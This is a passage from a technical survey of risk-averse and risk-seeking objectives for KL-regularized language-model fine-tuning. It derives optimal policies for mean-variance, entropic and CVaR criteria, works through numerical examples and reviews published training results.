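where Q(p) is the p-quantile and the weights φ integrate to one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use such measures for the costs of harmful responses, with weights that increase with the quantile. For rewards, the weights of a risk-averse measure decrease. Constant weights give the mean, and weights of 1/α up to p = α and zero afterwards give CVaR.

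To find the slope, let P(t) be the probability of a reward of at most t and let Φ(p) be the integral of φ from 0 to p. Integration by parts gives

ρ(π) = r_max − ∫ Φ(P(t)) dt, with t running from r_min to r_max.

Adding a small probability ε at reward level r raises P(t) by ε for every t ≥ r, which changes ρ by −ε times the integral of φ(P(t)) from r to r_max. Dividing this change by ε and differentiating with respect to r gives φ(P(r)), so the slope of the implied reward is the risk weight at the response's own quantile.

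With only a few responses, P(t) is flat between neighbouring reward levels, so the curve consists of straight segments with a bend at each response. The worst-case ratio for a response is the average of φ over the range of quantiles it occupies, and this average lies between the slopes on either side of the bend.

If φ(p) = 2(1 − p), then ρ is the expected reward of the worse of two independent draws from the policy. In the running example, the gap in implied reward between A and C is 4 × 2(1 − π*(C)), and the gap between B and A is 2π*(B). Solving these equations with the Gibbs formula gives the last column below. The middle column is the mean–variance case at θ = 1.

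| | Expectation | Mean minus half the variance | Worse of two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| π*(A) | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.409 |
| π*(B) | 0.562 | 0.578 | 0.590 |
| π*(C) | 0.012 | 0.00007 | 0.0015 |
| Worst-case ratio at A | 1 | 1.578 | 1.588 |
| Worst-case ratio at B | 1 | 0.578 | 0.590 |
| Worst-case ratio at C | 1 | 5.578 | 1.998 |
| Implied gap, B over A | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Implied gap, A over C | 4.00 | 14.31 | 7.99 |

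The ratios in each column average one under that column's policy. Both risk-averse functionals change the gap between the two acceptable responses only slightly, but they widen the gap between A and the harmful response C to at least twice its true size.

### Mean minus variance

For ρ = E[r] − (θ/2) Var(r), write the variance as E[r²] − m², where m is the policy's mean reward. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives r − (θ/2)(r² − 2mr). After completing the square and dropping a constant, the score is

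r(y) − (θ/2)(r(y) − m)².

The policy enters only through its mean reward m, so we can look for the fixed point by iterating on m alone. We start with the mean reward under π_ref, form the Gibbs policy for the resulting score, compute that policy's mean reward, and repeat. At θ = 1, the running example gives 1, 1.506, 1.569, 1.577 and then 1.578, where it settles. One number is enough because the variance is linear in π among policies with the same mean. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that, among optimized certainty equivalents, only the mean–variance criterion, which includes the expectation as the case θ = 0, has this property.

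The slope is 1 − θ(r − m), the worst-case ratio from the duality calculation with c = θ/2. It is negative when r exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ, so a higher reward then gives a lower score. Suppose that B's reward is 10 and that the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.895, 0.005 and 0.1. At β = 2, the risk-neutral optimum raises B's probability from 0.5 per cent to 33 per cent. With the variance penalty at θ = 1, the optimal policy answers A almost every time. Its mean reward is 0.999, and the scores of B and C are −30.5 and −11.0. Because B's reward is so far from the mean, the policy gives B a probability of less than one in a billion, far below that of C, the harmful response.

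*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) requires the utility u to be non-decreasing. The chi-squared functional meets this requirement because its utility is constant after its peak. It gives all responses beyond the peak the same score, however good they are.

### Why there can be several local optima

Optimized certainty equivalents, including mean–variance, are convex in the policy because each is a maximum over η of expressions that are linear in π. A spectral measure with decreasing weights is also convex because it is an average of CVaRs at different levels. The KL term −β KL(π‖π_ref) is concave, so F, the sum of the risk measure and the KL term, need not be convex or concave.

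Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, prove that the expectation is the only risk-averse functional that is concave in π. They work with losses, so their results appear with the opposite sign. For rewards, a risk-averse functional ρ is at most the policy's mean reward. If ρ is also concave in π, it is at least the average, under π, of its values for the individual responses. Each response has a sure reward, which is also its value under ρ, so this average is the mean reward and ρ must be the expectation.

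Not every coherent functional is convex in the policy either, and Acciaio and Svindland construct one that is not. Every coherent functional that depends only on the distribution of rewards is a minimum over spectral measures. Each spectral measure is convex in the policy, but a minimum of convex functions need not be convex.

This difficulty does not arise in ordinary robust machine learning, where the data distribution is fixed and the model's parameters change only the losses. Chouzenoux and colleagues can therefore minimize a convex risk measure over the parameters and obtain a convex problem. Here, the policy is itself the distribution over which risk is taken, so changing it changes the probabilities.

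A large enough KL coefficient restores concavity. In the mean–variance case, consider a small change v in the probabilities, with Σ v(y) = 0. The second derivative of F in that direction is

θ(Σ v(y) r(y))² − β Σ v(y)²/π(y).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first term is at most θ Var_π(r) Σ v(y)²/π(y), so F is concave wherever θ Var_π(r) ≤ β. If the rewards have range R, their variance is at most R²/4, so F is concave everywhere and the optimum is unique when β ≥ θR²/4. In the running example R = 5, so at θ = 2 this condition is β ≥ 12.5.

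At β = 2 and θ = 2, the example has two local optima. One is (0.409, 0.591, 0.0000003), with a score of 1.052. The other is (0.016, 0.0002, 0.984), which gives the harmful response, C, 98 per cent of the time and scores −7.577. It is a local optimum because a policy that nearly always answers C has almost no variance. Slightly raising the probability of A would increase the mean, but the added variance would outweigh the gain.

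Risk-seeking functionals do not have this problem, because adding a multiple of the variance, instead of subtracting it, makes ρ concave in π and leaves one optimum. *Differential Beliefs in Financial Markets Under Information Constraints* (2025) similarly minimizes a convex objective, the sum of a KL divergence and the squared distance between a mean and a target. Its solution is also a Gibbs distribution that depends on its own mean, but convexity guarantees that only one value of the mean is self-consistent.

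### A search over one number

For optimized certainty equivalents, the structure that causes the non-concavity also gives a way around it. The risk value is a maximum over η, and the training problem is a maximum over π, so we can take them in the other order:

max over π of F(π) = max over η of { η + max over π of { E_π[u(r − η)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) } }.

The inner problem is ordinary KL-regularized training with reward u(r − η). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its solution for an arbitrary score, and here it is

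π_η(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(u(r(y) − η)/β).

Substituting its value leaves a function of one variable,

V(η) = η + β log E_ref[exp(u(r − η)/β)].

The global maximum of V gives the global optimum of F, however many local optima F has. The derivative is

V′(η) = 1 − E_{π_η}[u′(r − η)],

so V is stationary exactly when the slope of the score averages one under its own Gibbs policy. This also limits the search. If η lies below every reward, all the slopes are at most one and V cannot fall as η rises. If η lies above every reward, V cannot rise. We therefore need to look only between the lowest and highest rewards.

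V can still have several peaks, but plotting it or evaluating it on a grid will reveal them. For mean–variance, V′(η) is θ times the difference between the mean reward of π_η and η, so V rises wherever the mean exceeds η. At θ = 2 and β = 2, the running example gives these values.

| η | V(η) | Mean reward of π_η | π_η(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −7.580 | −2.950 | 0.988 |
| −2.936 | −7.577 | −2.936 | 0.984 |
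| −2.3 | −7.714 | −2.301 | 0.827 |
| 0 | −0.870 | 1.226 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.789 | 1.444 | 0.000005 |
| 1.591 | 1.052 | 1.591 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 1.685 | 0.00000005 |

The two local optima appear as peaks at η = −2.936 and η = 1.591, with a trough near −2.3 between them. Repeated fixed-point steps from the reference policy, whose mean is 1, reach the better peak.

Starting the iteration at the reference policy does not always find the best policy. With θ = 1, the original reference probabilities and B's reward set to 10, the reference mean is 4.2. The same iteration then moves to 2.546, 1.001 and 0.998, ending at a policy that nearly always answers A and scores −0.385. A search over η between −3 and 10 finds the other peak, where the policy nearly always answers B and scores 8.167. The iteration misses this peak because B's reward is 5.8 above the initial mean and A's is only 3.2 below,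 so the variance penalty initially favours A.

Wang and colleagues use the same exchange for reinforcement learning over many steps, without the KL penalty. They treat η as an initial budget and subtract each reward as it arrives. At the end, the agent receives the utility of the total reward minus the original budget. An ordinary algorithm can solve this problem for each budget, and an outer search chooses the best budget. They warn that methods that guarantee only a local optimum can return a policy much worse than the optimal one.

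The search is harder for a language model, because each prompt has its own reward distribution and so its own best η. For the CVaR of the regularized return, Liu and colleagues train a second neural network to predict the threshold from the prompt and the risk level, and update it together with the policy by gradient ascent. They prove convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the global optimum. In a one-dimensional test problem, Nass and colleagues found that risk-averse gradient updates always reduced the policy's exploration, which can make training settle too early.

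When the penalty is outside the functional, V provides an alternative to joint training. The only expectation in V is under π_ref, so one sample of scored reference responses per prompt can be used to estimate V for every η. The estimate becomes unreliable if β is small, because a few rare responses then dominate the exponential average.

Spectral measures generally need more than one threshold. Blier-Wong and colleagues show why with an example in which a fair coin decides which of two firms takes which of two losses. The coin adds risk, but under an optimized certainty equivalent, some side payment between the firms removes all of the added risk. For CVaR, the right payment depends on the level, so an average of two CVaRs can leave some added risk whatever the payment (at least 1/6 in their example), and such an average is therefore not an optimized certainty equivalent. A mixture of the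 mean and a single CVaR is still one, and needs only one η. For a weighted average of K CVaRs, each level has its own η, the maximizations can still be swapped, and the search has K dimensions. The score is then the weighted sum of K terms of the form min((r − η_k)/α_k, 0).

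## Entropic risk over the policy's responses

For entropic risk we can write the moving score out in full. Let M(π) = Σ π(y) exp(−θr(y)), so that the risk value of the policy is η = −(1/θ) log M(π). Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives

D(y; π) = −(1/θ) exp(−θr(y))/M(π) = −(1/θ) exp(−θ(r(y) − η)),

because 1/M(π) = exp(θη). Putting this score into the optimality condition gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(−exp(−θ(r(y) − η*))/(βθ)) / Z,

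where η* is the entropic certainty equivalent of π* itself. (For entropic risk the best threshold of the optimized certainty equivalent is the certainty equivalent, hence the shared symbol.)

The implied reward is therefore an exponential transform of r, centred at η*, not a certainty equivalent. Each response has a fixed reward here, so its certainty equivalent is r(y), and the risk comes from which response the policy draws. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), by contrast, each response's reward is uncertain, and the entropic formula gives its certainty equivalent.

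To recover DPO, add the constant 1/θ to the score, which does not change the policy, and expand for small θ:

(1 − exp(−θ(r − η*)))/θ = (r − η*) − (θ/2)(r − η*)² + …

As θ goes to zero, only r − η* remains, and the policy becomes the standard Gibbs policy. The next term in the expansion in θ is the mean–variance correction, with η* in place of the mean. If the KL penalty is placed inside the functional, the double exponential disappears and the standard Gibbs policy is optimal for every positive θ.

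The certainty equivalent η* affects the solution only by rescaling the KL coefficient. Since exp(−θ(r − η*)) = exp(−θr) exp(θη*), π* is the Gibbs policy for the fixed score −exp(−θr)/θ with KL coefficient β exp(−θη*) in place of β. This simplification is special to entropic risk. M is linear in π, so without the penalty the entropic value ranks policies exactly as an expected utility does. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that among optimized certainty equivalents with a non-decreasing utility, only the entropic ones (with the expectation as a limiting case) preserve the ranking of two gambles when each is mixed 50–50 with the same third gamble.

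### The running example

We can find η* by the same iteration as for mean–variance, starting from the certainty equivalent of the reference policy. At θ = 1 the values are −0.809, 1.244, 1.422, 1.441 and 1.443, and converge to 1.444. The table gives the solutions for several θ, all at β = 2.

| θ | η* | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Implied gap, B over A | Implied gap, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
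| −1 | 1.610 | 0.412 | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 0 (standard Gibbs) | 1.516 | 0.426 | 0.562 | 0.012 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.520 | 0.428 | 0.565 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 5.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.508 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.00002 | 1.01 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 1.444 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.99 | 83.5 |

The policy at θ = 1 scores 1.173 on the risk-averse objective, and the standard Gibbs policy scores 0.570. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing C. If we delete C from the standard Gibbs policy and rescale the other probabilities, we get (0.431, 0.569, 0), which also scores 1.173 to three decimals. In this example, moderate risk aversion works like ordinary RLHF followed by a filter that removes C.

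The figure of 6 × 10⁻²⁰ has little practical meaning. Raising C's probability to one in a million would lower the score by less than 0.0001, so no real training run would reach the exact optimum. A trained model will therefore not reproduce the gap of 83.5 that the formula implies, and a preference loss built from this solution has to account for the mismatch.

At θ = −1, the distortion is reversed. The exponential flattens differences among low rewards, so the gap between A and C shrinks from 4 to 0.53, and the harmful response still has a probability of 6.3 per cent.

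### One solution or several

For negative θ, the risk value is log M(π)/|θ|. This is concave in π because M is linear, and subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so the risk-seeking problem has one solution. For positive θ, the risk value is −log M(π)/θ, which is convex in π, like every optimized certainty equivalent, so the risk-averse problem can have several solutions.

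The argument used for mean–variance also gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness here. The objective is concave wherever the worst-case ratio exp(−θ(r − η)) has variance at most βθ under the policy. If the rewards have range R, this variance never exceeds sinh²(θR/2), so the optimum is unique whenever βθ ≥ sinh²(θR/2). With R = 5 and θ = 1, the condition requires β ≥ 36.6. It is far from necessary, since the example still has only one optimum at β = 2.

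A second optimum appears at θ = 15. The better of the two is (0.540, 0.460, 0) to three decimals, with a score of 0.83, and repeated steps from the θ = 1 solution lead to it. Repeated steps from the reference policy end instead at (0.522, 0.418, 0.060), with a score of −2.83. With θ this high, the entropic value is close to −3 + log(1/π(C))/15 unless C is almost impossible, so halving C's probability raises this value by only 0.046, and the KL penalty soon cancels such small gains. Extreme risk aversion can therefore leave a policy that gives the harmful response 6 per cent of the time, five times as often as the standard Gibbs policy does.

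### Errors in the reward

A learned reward model sometimes gives a bad response a very high score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty limits the effect of such errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Their construction gives probability c/t to responses with rewards above t, which raises the mean by about c, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If the rewards in the tail are errors, the policy's true quality may be no better than the reference policy's.

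The two open reward models examined looked mostly light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, was also searched for token sequences that it would score too highly. Using the best of these sequences in 1 per cent of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

Kwa and colleagues' construction gains almost nothing under a risk-averse entropic value. Moving probability p to other responses, however high their rewards, raises the value by at most −(1/θ) log(1 − p), or about p/θ when p is small. The score in the formula for π* is always below zero, so no response contributes more to Z than its reference probability.

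Suppose the example has a fourth response that is worthless but mistakenly assigned a reward of 27, and that its reference probability is one in a million. The standard Gibbs policy produces this response 27 per cent of the time, while the risk-averse policy at θ = 1 produces it about two times in a million.

This protection is limited because the ceiling applies for a given η*, and η* can change. If the mistaken reward is 100, a policy that always gives the fourth response has no risk. Its value is 100 and its KL penalty is 2 log(10⁶) = 27.6, for a score of 72.4. The global optimum is then as bad as the standard Gibbs policy. The earlier solution is still a local optimum, and steps from the reference policy still reach it, but a search over all values of η would find the bad global optimum.

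The same happens with any heavy upper tail. If we restrict the reference policy to responses with rewards above t, the risk-averse score is at least t − β log(1/P(r > t)), which grows without limit as t increases. A fixed KL coefficient therefore does not protect the risk-averse problem from such errors. A cap on the KL divergence bounds the entropic value, because the policy must then leave some probability on ordinary responses, but it does not bound the expected reward.

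Errors at the low end are magnified instead. The slope of the implied reward at θ = 1 is 0.57 at B, 1.56 at A and 85 at C, so an error of 0.1 in C's reward shifts its implied reward by about 9. If a good response is mistakenly given a reward of −3, the policy almost never produces it, just as it almost never produces C. This does little harm if such mistakes are rare, since giving up responses that hold a small share ε of the reference probability adds only about βε to the penalty. It does more harm if the reward model underrates a whole class of good answers. Risk aversion also can't help with a harmful response that the reward model scores as acceptable. If C's recorded reward were 1, its probability would be 8 per cent under both the risk-averse and the standard policy.

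Risk-seeking objectives are much more exposed to errors in the upper tail of the reward. Even normally distributed errors, which are light-tailed, make the objective unbounded. For a standard normal reward and large x, moving probability 1/x² to rewards above x gives a KL divergence of only about 1/2, while the entropic value is at least x − (2/|θ|) log x. Risk-seeking training is therefore safer with rewards that have an upper limit, such as a score for whether an answer is correct.

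### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. With t = −θ > 0, the risk-seeking value is (1/t) log(1 + p(exp(t) − 1)). The gap in implied reward between a correct and a wrong answer is the slope of this value in p:

Δ(p) = (exp(t) − 1) / (t(1 + p(exp(t) − 1))).

The true reward gap between right and wrong responses is 1. Because the reward takes only two values, any transform of it is a rescaling and a shift, so the optimal policy is the standard Gibbs policy with β/Δ(p) in place of β. At t = 2, Δ(p) falls from 3.19 when p is near 0 to 0.43 when p is near 1, and it equals 1 at p = 0.34. Risk-seeking at this t therefore loosens the KL penalty on prompts where the policy's success rate p is below 0.34 and tightens it where p is higher.

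The formula uses the trained policy's success rate, so we again have to solve for it. The trained policy's odds of success are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(Δ(p)/β). The results below use β = 1 and θ = −2.

| Success rate of π_ref | Risk-neutral optimum | Risk-seeking optimum | Δ at the risk-seeking optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.078 | 2.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.650 | 0.62 |
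| 0.90 | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.46 |

For risk-averse training, the factor instead rises with p, from 0.43 to 3.19 at θ = 2, so the pressure is greatest on prompts the policy already answers well.

Researchers often measure reasoning models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For one prompt this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, whose slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1), plays the same role as Δ. With k = 4, the slope falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.004 at p = 0.9, whereas the entropic factor at θ = −2 falls only from 0.76 to 0.47. An entropic objective therefore gives more weight to hard prompts but still gives some to easy ones.

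### Risk-seeking training in practice

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, tested this on mathematics problems. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version, RS-GRPO, replaces the difference from the average with

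(1/t)(exp(t·r(y))/(mean of exp(t·r) over the group) − 1),

which estimates the entropic score D up to a constant. They trained five models, mostly with t = 2, and evaluated them on six benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, for five of the runs.

| Model, training data | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
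| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO, with little or no loss in pass@1. For the 7B model trained on DeepMath, two methods designed for pass@k had higher pass@32 scores than RS-GRPO, at 49.8 and 51.0, but their pass@1 was more than 2 points lower. Even with RS-GRPO, pass@32 was sometimes lower after training than before. On MATH500, the pass@32 of Llama 3.1 8B was 89.6 before training, 78.4 after GRPO and 83.8 after RS-GRPO.

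Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains to escaping local optima. In a toy problem with 100 actions, a policy that started near an action with reward 0.6 stayed there for t below 4, but found the best action, with reward 1, for t of 4 or more. They also prove that an ordinary gradient step can lower the probability of the best action, while a sufficiently risk-seeking step always raises it. But the proof that an ordinary step can lower this probability requires an action with a reward strictly between the best and the worst. A pass/fail reward has no such action, so the proof does not explain the mathematics results.

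The factor Δ(p) is a better explanation. Their formulas leave out the KL penalty, and without it every objective that increases with p has its optimum for a single prompt at a success rate of 1. The choice of objective instead changes how training divides its effort among prompts. The results for the 7B model trained on DeepMath are consistent with this. About 8 per cent of the prompts that GRPO never solved had success rates of up to 0.4 under RS-GRPO, and 3 per cent moved in the opposite direction. RS-GRPO was slightly less reliable on some prompts that GRPO always solved.

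Rewards with many levels make the choice of θ harder. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a single research problem with the aim of finding one excellent solution. Their update weights each sampled solution by

w(y) − 1 − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where w(y) = exp(t·r(y))/E_π[exp(t·r)].

The expected update vanishes when this quantity is the same for every response, so π* is proportional to π_ref exp(w/λ). This is the entropic solution with λ = βt. They found that no constant t worked well across tasks. A large t made early training unstable, and a small t gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. They therefore adjust t for each starting point. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), they choose t so that weighting the sampled solutions by exp(t·r) gives a distribution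 whose KL divergence from equal weights is log 2, the same as if they kept the best half of the samples and discarded the rest.

With 50 training steps of 512 samples each, the method lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for a GPU programming contest that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 processor, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. Drawing the same number of samples from the untrained model gave a bound of 0.380906 and a program that ran in 9,220 microseconds. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the entropic objective, because the method also reuses earlier solutions.

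### Risk-averse training and later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, derive the risk-averse objective from a different problem. Developers often fine-tune a trained model on a new task, which can erase earlier behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore maximize the lowest expected reward among all policies within a given KL distance of the trained one, while keeping the usual penalty for moving away from π_ref. By the duality for entropic risk, this becomes the objective of this section, with θ as the inverse of the KL constraint's multiplier. The worst-case reweighting q then represents the most damaging fine-tuned version of the policy.

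They estimate the entropic value within GRPO from groups of eight answers. The score D is negative for every response, which is harmless in the exact formula, where only differences matter, but with so few samples the gradient pushes down every answer in the group. The policy collapsed into random tokens unless they added back the constant 1/θ. The logarithm of a small-sample average is also biased, and models trained without correcting this bias lost more of their safety behaviour in later fine-tuning. Exponentiating rewards during training can also cause numerical overflow, as Granados and Pacheco (2026) found in control tasks in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. Sabbaghi and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward before exponentiating, which shift invariance permits.

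They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. Before the fine-tuning, the GRPO model and the risk-averse model with θ = 0.5 both solved 73.0 per cent of MATH500. Afterwards, the GRPO model solved 42.3 per cent and the risk-averse model 64.5 per cent, while their scores on a coding benchmark were almost identical. A more risk-averse model, with θ = 10, solved 54.6 per cent after the fine-tuning, fewer than the model with θ = 0.5. They approximate the best θ as √(2δ) divided by the standard deviation of the reward, where δ is the KL distance that the later fine-tuning is likely to cover.

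The reward in this experiment was mostly pass/fail, with a small bonus for format, and β was only 0.0001. As with RS-GRPO, the objective therefore acted mainly by weighting prompts. At θ = 0.5, the factor for a pure pass/fail reward rises from 0.79 on problems the policy never solves to 1.30 on problems it always solves. Pushing nearly reliable answers closer to certainty may have made them harder to lose.

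## CVaR over the policy's responses

CVaR depends only on the worst α fraction of a policy's responses, so maximizing it under a KL penalty does not favor excellent responses over acceptable ones. The optimal policy makes bad responses much rarer and keeps the others in the same relative proportions as in the reference policy. This policy can also change abruptly with β, because the objective often has more than one local optimum.

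### The optimal policy

Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the variational formula for CVaR in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), a paper on investment portfolios. With (z)₊ for the larger of z and 0, it is

CVaR(r) = max over η of η − (1/α) E[(η − r)₊].

The η that attains the maximum is the α-quantile of the reward. As with any optimized certainty equivalent, we can fix η and choose the policy first. The score is then −(η − r)₊/α, and its Gibbs policy is the unique solution, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves:

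π_η(y) = π_ref(y) exp(−(η − r(y))₊/(αβ)) / Z(η).

Substituting the inner solution leaves a function of the threshold alone,

V(η) = η + β log Z(η), where Z(η) = E_ref[exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ))].

The slope of V is 1 − P(r < η)/α just to the left of η and 1 − P(r ≤ η)/α just to the right, with both probabilities taken under π_η. At a maximum the left slope cannot be negative and the right slope cannot be positive, which gives

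P(r < η*) ≤ α ≤ P(r ≤ η*) under π*.

The best threshold η* is therefore an α-quantile of the reward under the optimal policy π* itself, not under the reference policy.

The implied reward is s(y) = −(η* − r(y))₊/α, up to a constant. Below the threshold η*, its slope is 1/α, so the policy reweights these responses as standard training would with αβ in place of β. Above the threshold, the slope is zero, so any two responses keep the ratio of probabilities they had under π_ref, however different their rewards. If rewards are continuous, this flat region holds 1 − α of the trained policy's responses. At α = 0.1, two independent responses both fall in it 81 per cent of the time. DPO's formula would predict an even chance of either being preferred, so it cannot fit such pairs.

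In the running example at α = 0.1 and β = 2, the best threshold is 1, which is the reward of A. The factor for C is exp(−4/0.2), about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the optimal policy is (0.556, 0.444, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). The harmful response C almost never appears, while A and B keep the 5 to 4 ratio they have under π_ref. This policy scores 0.789 on the CVaR objective, compared with 0.342 for the standard Gibbs policy, but its average reward is slightly lower, at 1.444 compared with 1.516.

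The next table gives the optimal policy at other risk levels, with β still 2.

| α | η* | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Implied gap, B over A | Implied gap, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard Gibbs) | 2 or more | 0.426 | 0.562 | 0.012 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.315 | 0.684 | 0.001 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 40 |
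| 0.05 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 | 80 |

Risk aversion can raise or lower B's probability, depending on α. At α = 0.5, the threshold is B's own reward, so A counts as a bad response and B gains more than under standard training. Below about α = 0.41, the threshold drops to A's reward and B loses its whole advantage.

### Two optima and a jump

The set of responses with reward below η does not change as η moves between two neighbouring reward levels. On that interval, V has the form η + β log(a + b exp(−η/(αβ))), which is convex in η, so V can peak only at reward levels. For α = 0.1, V takes these values:

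| η | V(η) at β = 2 | V(η) at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.000 | −3.000 |
| −2 | −2.209 | −2.105 |
| 0 | −0.211 | −0.105 |
| 1 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| 1.25 | 0.030 | 0.431 |
| 1.5 | −0.137 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 1.084 |
| 2.5 | −4.316 | −3.416 |

Both columns have peaks at η = 1 and η = 2. The second peak corresponds to a policy that nearly always answers B, with probabilities (0.008, 0.992, 3 × 10⁻¹²) at β = 2. This peak is the global optimum at β = 1 but only a local one at β = 2.

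To find where they change places, ignore the tiny factors for responses below the threshold. Each peak then has height

η + β log P_ref(r ≥ η).

The first term is the floor that the policy guarantees, and the second is the penalty for excluding reference responses below it. A floor of 1 keeps 90 per cent of the reference probability and a floor of 2 keeps 40 per cent. The higher floor is optimal when β log(0.9/0.4) is less than 1, that is, when β is below about 1.23. As β falls below that value, B's probability in the optimal policy jumps from 44 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. In standard training, by contrast, the Gibbs policy varies smoothly with β.

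A training run that improves the policy in small steps may not follow the jump. As long as A has a probability above 0.1, the worst tenth of responses consists of A, and CVaR stays at 1 however much B gains. Until A's probability falls below 0.1, moving towards B therefore increases the KL penalty without raising CVaR. The peak at η = 1 remains at every β, even when the penalty is nearly zero and the best policy is to answer B every time.

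The same obstacle can keep training stuck at the reference policy. At α = 0.05, CVaR depends only on the worst 5 per cent of responses, and the reference policy gives C a probability of 10 per cent. Making C slightly rarer leaves the worst 5 per cent unchanged, so the reference policy is a local optimum, with a score of −3. CVaR improves only once C's probability falls below 5 per cent. The KL penalty for getting there is only 0.033, but a gradient computed at the reference policy doesn't favour making C rarer.

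*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by introducing risk aversion gradually. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and uses whole batches for a set number of steps. Each batch is then shrunk at a constant rate until only the worst returns remain, where returns include each response's share of the KL penalty. This kind of schedule overcomes the obstacle in the running example because ordinary training first reduces C to about 1 per cent.

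But the speed of the schedule determines which optimum the policy reaches. If α falls from 1 to 0.1 slowly enough for the policy to settle at each level, the threshold stays at 2 and training ends at the policy that nearly always answers B, which scores 0.184. If α drops to 0.1 in one step, the threshold falls to 1 and training ends at the better optimum, which scores 0.789.

### Published closed forms

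For bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives the closed form only for the mean reward. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026) derive the same CVaR policy for image and molecule generators in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*. They use the same exchange of maximizations, with α and β swapped. They assume that rewards are bounded and have a continuous distribution under the pretrained model. Continuity ensures that exactly a share α of the trained model's samples falls below the threshold. The policy formula does not need continuity, so it also applies to a small set of responses such as A, B and C.

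Their method first finds the threshold from scored samples of the pretrained model, and then fine-tunes the model once on the score −(η* − r)₊/α. The first stage uses gradient ascent, which they justify with a theorem that V is strictly concave and so has a single peak. The running example contradicts this because its V has two peaks. The contradiction remains when the rewards are continuous. Spreading each reward evenly over the values within 0.01 of it makes the distribution continuous and changes V by at most 0.1 anywhere, too little to remove either peak.

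The error is in the second derivative. Let P be the probability of a reward below η under π_η, and f the density of the reward at η. Then

V″(η) = P(1 − P)/(α²β) − f/α.

The proof by Wang, De Santi and colleagues gives the first term a minus sign and leaves out the second. With the correct expression, V curves upwards wherever rewards are sparse, as between A and B. At a peak, where P = α, the density must be at least (1 − α)/β.

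Their conclusion does hold when the logarithm of the reward's density under π_ref is concave. Because −(η − r)₊ is jointly concave in η and r, Z(η) is then the integral of a log-concave function, so log Z is concave in η by Prékopa's theorem. Normally distributed rewards satisfy this condition, including those in the two-dimensional illustration that Wang, De Santi and colleagues use. The condition fails for a prompt with mostly acceptable answers and a separate cluster of harmful ones. Whether or not it holds, the peaks of V for a finite sample lie at the sampled rewards, so we can find the maximum by evaluating V at each of them.

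They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with a reward model that predicts human ratings. Each fine-tuning method had 82 GPU hours.

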